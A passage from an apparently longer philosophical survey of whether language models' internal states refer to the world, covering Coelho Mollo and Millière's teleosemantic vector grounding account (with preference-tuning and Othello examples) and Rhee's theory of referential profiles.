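Nothing so far suggests that a model is more than an elaborate sign. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first posted in 2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal states can also be about things outside language, whatever readers make of its output. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that compute with vectors.

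Their theory is a kind of *teleosemantics*, which explains what a state is about by its function, in a sense close to Millikan's proper function. To be about something, a state must carry information about it, as smoke does about fire, though the causal route may be long. A selection process must also have kept the state because it carried that information. For example, some brain cells respond to edges in what an animal sees, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. When an optical illusion makes these cells respond where there is no edge, the response is an error because their function is to detect edges. Without that function, they would just be responding to a different pattern.

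A model trained on text can meet the information condition, because what people wrote about Peano shaped the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on such indirect routes to learn about quarks or ancient cities. The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the prediction can be right even when the sentence is false.

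Their clearest case is fine-tuning for factual accuracy. Suppose judges compare two answers to a question about where Peano taught, and prefer "Turin" to "Bologna" because it is true. One common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

Loss = −log σ(β[(log p(T) − log p₀(T)) − (log p(B) − log p₀(B))])

Here p(T) and p(B) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the preferred and the rejected answer, and p₀ denotes those probabilities before this stage. The constant β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favours "Turin" over "Bologna" by more than it did before. Over many such comparisons, training keeps the internal states that help the model give true answers. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, those states acquire the function of carrying information about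 the relevant facts, and a state that leads the model to write "Bologna" has failed at that function.

However, the formula contains only the judges' preferences. If every judge wrongly believed that Peano taught in Bologna, the same procedure would favour "Bologna". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes the related objection that pretraining leaves a model with states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs rather than the world. This objection looks right if the judges rely on memory, but if they check each answer against university records, an answer succeeds because of where Peano actually taught. Developers also reward models for code that passes tests, where success depends on what the code does rather than on anyone's opinion, but no such test exists for Peano's career.

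Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, should decide whether a model's states are about the world, when pretraining is what makes models impressive. In a 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's states can be about things without the system being impressive, as they are in many simple animals. They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model only to predict moves in records of Othello games, and found that it had learned to represent the state of the board. When they altered this representation so that a piece belonged to the other player, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board. But the moves in a game of Othello fix the position completely, whereas nothing written about Peano guarantees where he taught. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument probably works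 only in limited domains.

This account, like Kripke's, appeals to history, but to a different kind. In Kripke's account, a baptism fixes a word's reference and speakers pass it on, even through false sentences. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's, an internal state gets its function from its history. This requires no baptism, but the information the state carries must have helped it survive training. A rat can have such states without having any words, and a model might have some about things nobody has named. Conversely, suppose a minor mathematician's name appears only once in a model's training data, in a false sentence, and no judge ever rated an answer about her. The name could still refer to her, although no state of the model has the function of tracking her.

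A thought experiment in the 2025 draft shows another difference between the two accounts. Two models have exactly the same parameters, but one went through pretraining and preference tuning, while the other reached them by coincidence through pretraining alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that some states in the first model get their function from preference tuning, and that the same states in the other model lack that function. On Koch's account, "Peano" refers to Peano in the output of both models, because both learned the name from people's writing.

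Whether such states answer the objection about concepts depends on what a concept is. If a concept is only a reusable internal state that is about some kind of thing, a tuned model may have many, though Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that they may be "alien" and not match human ones. If having a concept takes understanding, their argument doesn't show that models have any. They say that a system can have states with content but no mind. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses similar theories to argue that the activity inside a language model refers to objects and can be true or false. It treats this as a first step towards deciding whether models have beliefs and desires.

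According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, adding a camera to a model does not settle whether its words refer. A model that has learned to match pictures with captions may represent only patterns in the pixels. The two philosophers are more hopeful about recent robots whose training connects what the robots see and do with whether they succeed.

### Rhee's referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a model's words can inherit a connection with things through human language. But he argues that this inherited history does not explain how the model uses a name once it has it. A causal chain from Paris to a chatbot's "Paris" does not explain why the chatbot handles the name differently when the subject is capitals, the Louvre, or Paris, Texas.

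Rhee explains this with *referential profiles*. A profile is an organised set of abilities to pick out the same thing again in a new context, tell it apart from similar things, draw inferences about it and respond to corrections. He points out that nobody can inspect another person's thoughts, so people judge whether someone is talking about Paris by such abilities. Human profiles draw on perception, memory and feeling, while a model's come only from the traces these leave in text, which is why Rhee calls any reference a model has derivative.

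He then asks where in a model a profile could be. Many of a model's steps turn one list of numbers, x, into another, y, by the rule

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

so the weight Wᵢⱼ measures how much a change in the number xⱼ changes the number yᵢ. No single weight stands for Paris. What the model has learned about the city is spread over a great many weights, most of which also help it to deal with other things.

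Training shapes these weights by contrast. For each token v that might come next, the model computes a score z, which it converts into a probability p. The effect of that score on the training loss L is

∂L/∂z = p − 1 for the token the writer used, and ∂L/∂z = p for every other token.

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1. The writer wrote "France", so the target probabilities are 1 and 0, and the model's probabilities differ from them by −0.4 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the score of "France" and slightly lowers the score of "Texas". In a sentence about driving to Paris from Dallas, it may do the opposite. After many such adjustments, the surrounding words determine which city's profile the model activates. Rhee thinks some hallucinations occur when a model activates the wrong profile.

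This is a helpful account of what a model does with a name, and it fits Sakata and colleagues' finding that models separate the two Georgias internally. It is less convincing as an account of reference itself. Rhee describes reference as the "organized convergence" of a speaker's various routes to a thing. That sounds like Searle's cluster of descriptions with practical abilities added, and Luke is a problem for both, because his only substantial route to Peano leads to Gödel. The two models trained on Earth and Twin Earth raise a similar problem, because they have exactly the same profile for "water", yet on an externalist view their words refer to different liquids.

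Rhee can avoid these problems if the chain determines what a name refers to and the profile explains only how the model uses it. He presents his view as an extension of externalism, so this is probably the better reading. A model with a very thin profile of Peano would then still refer to him, though it would make many mistakes about him.
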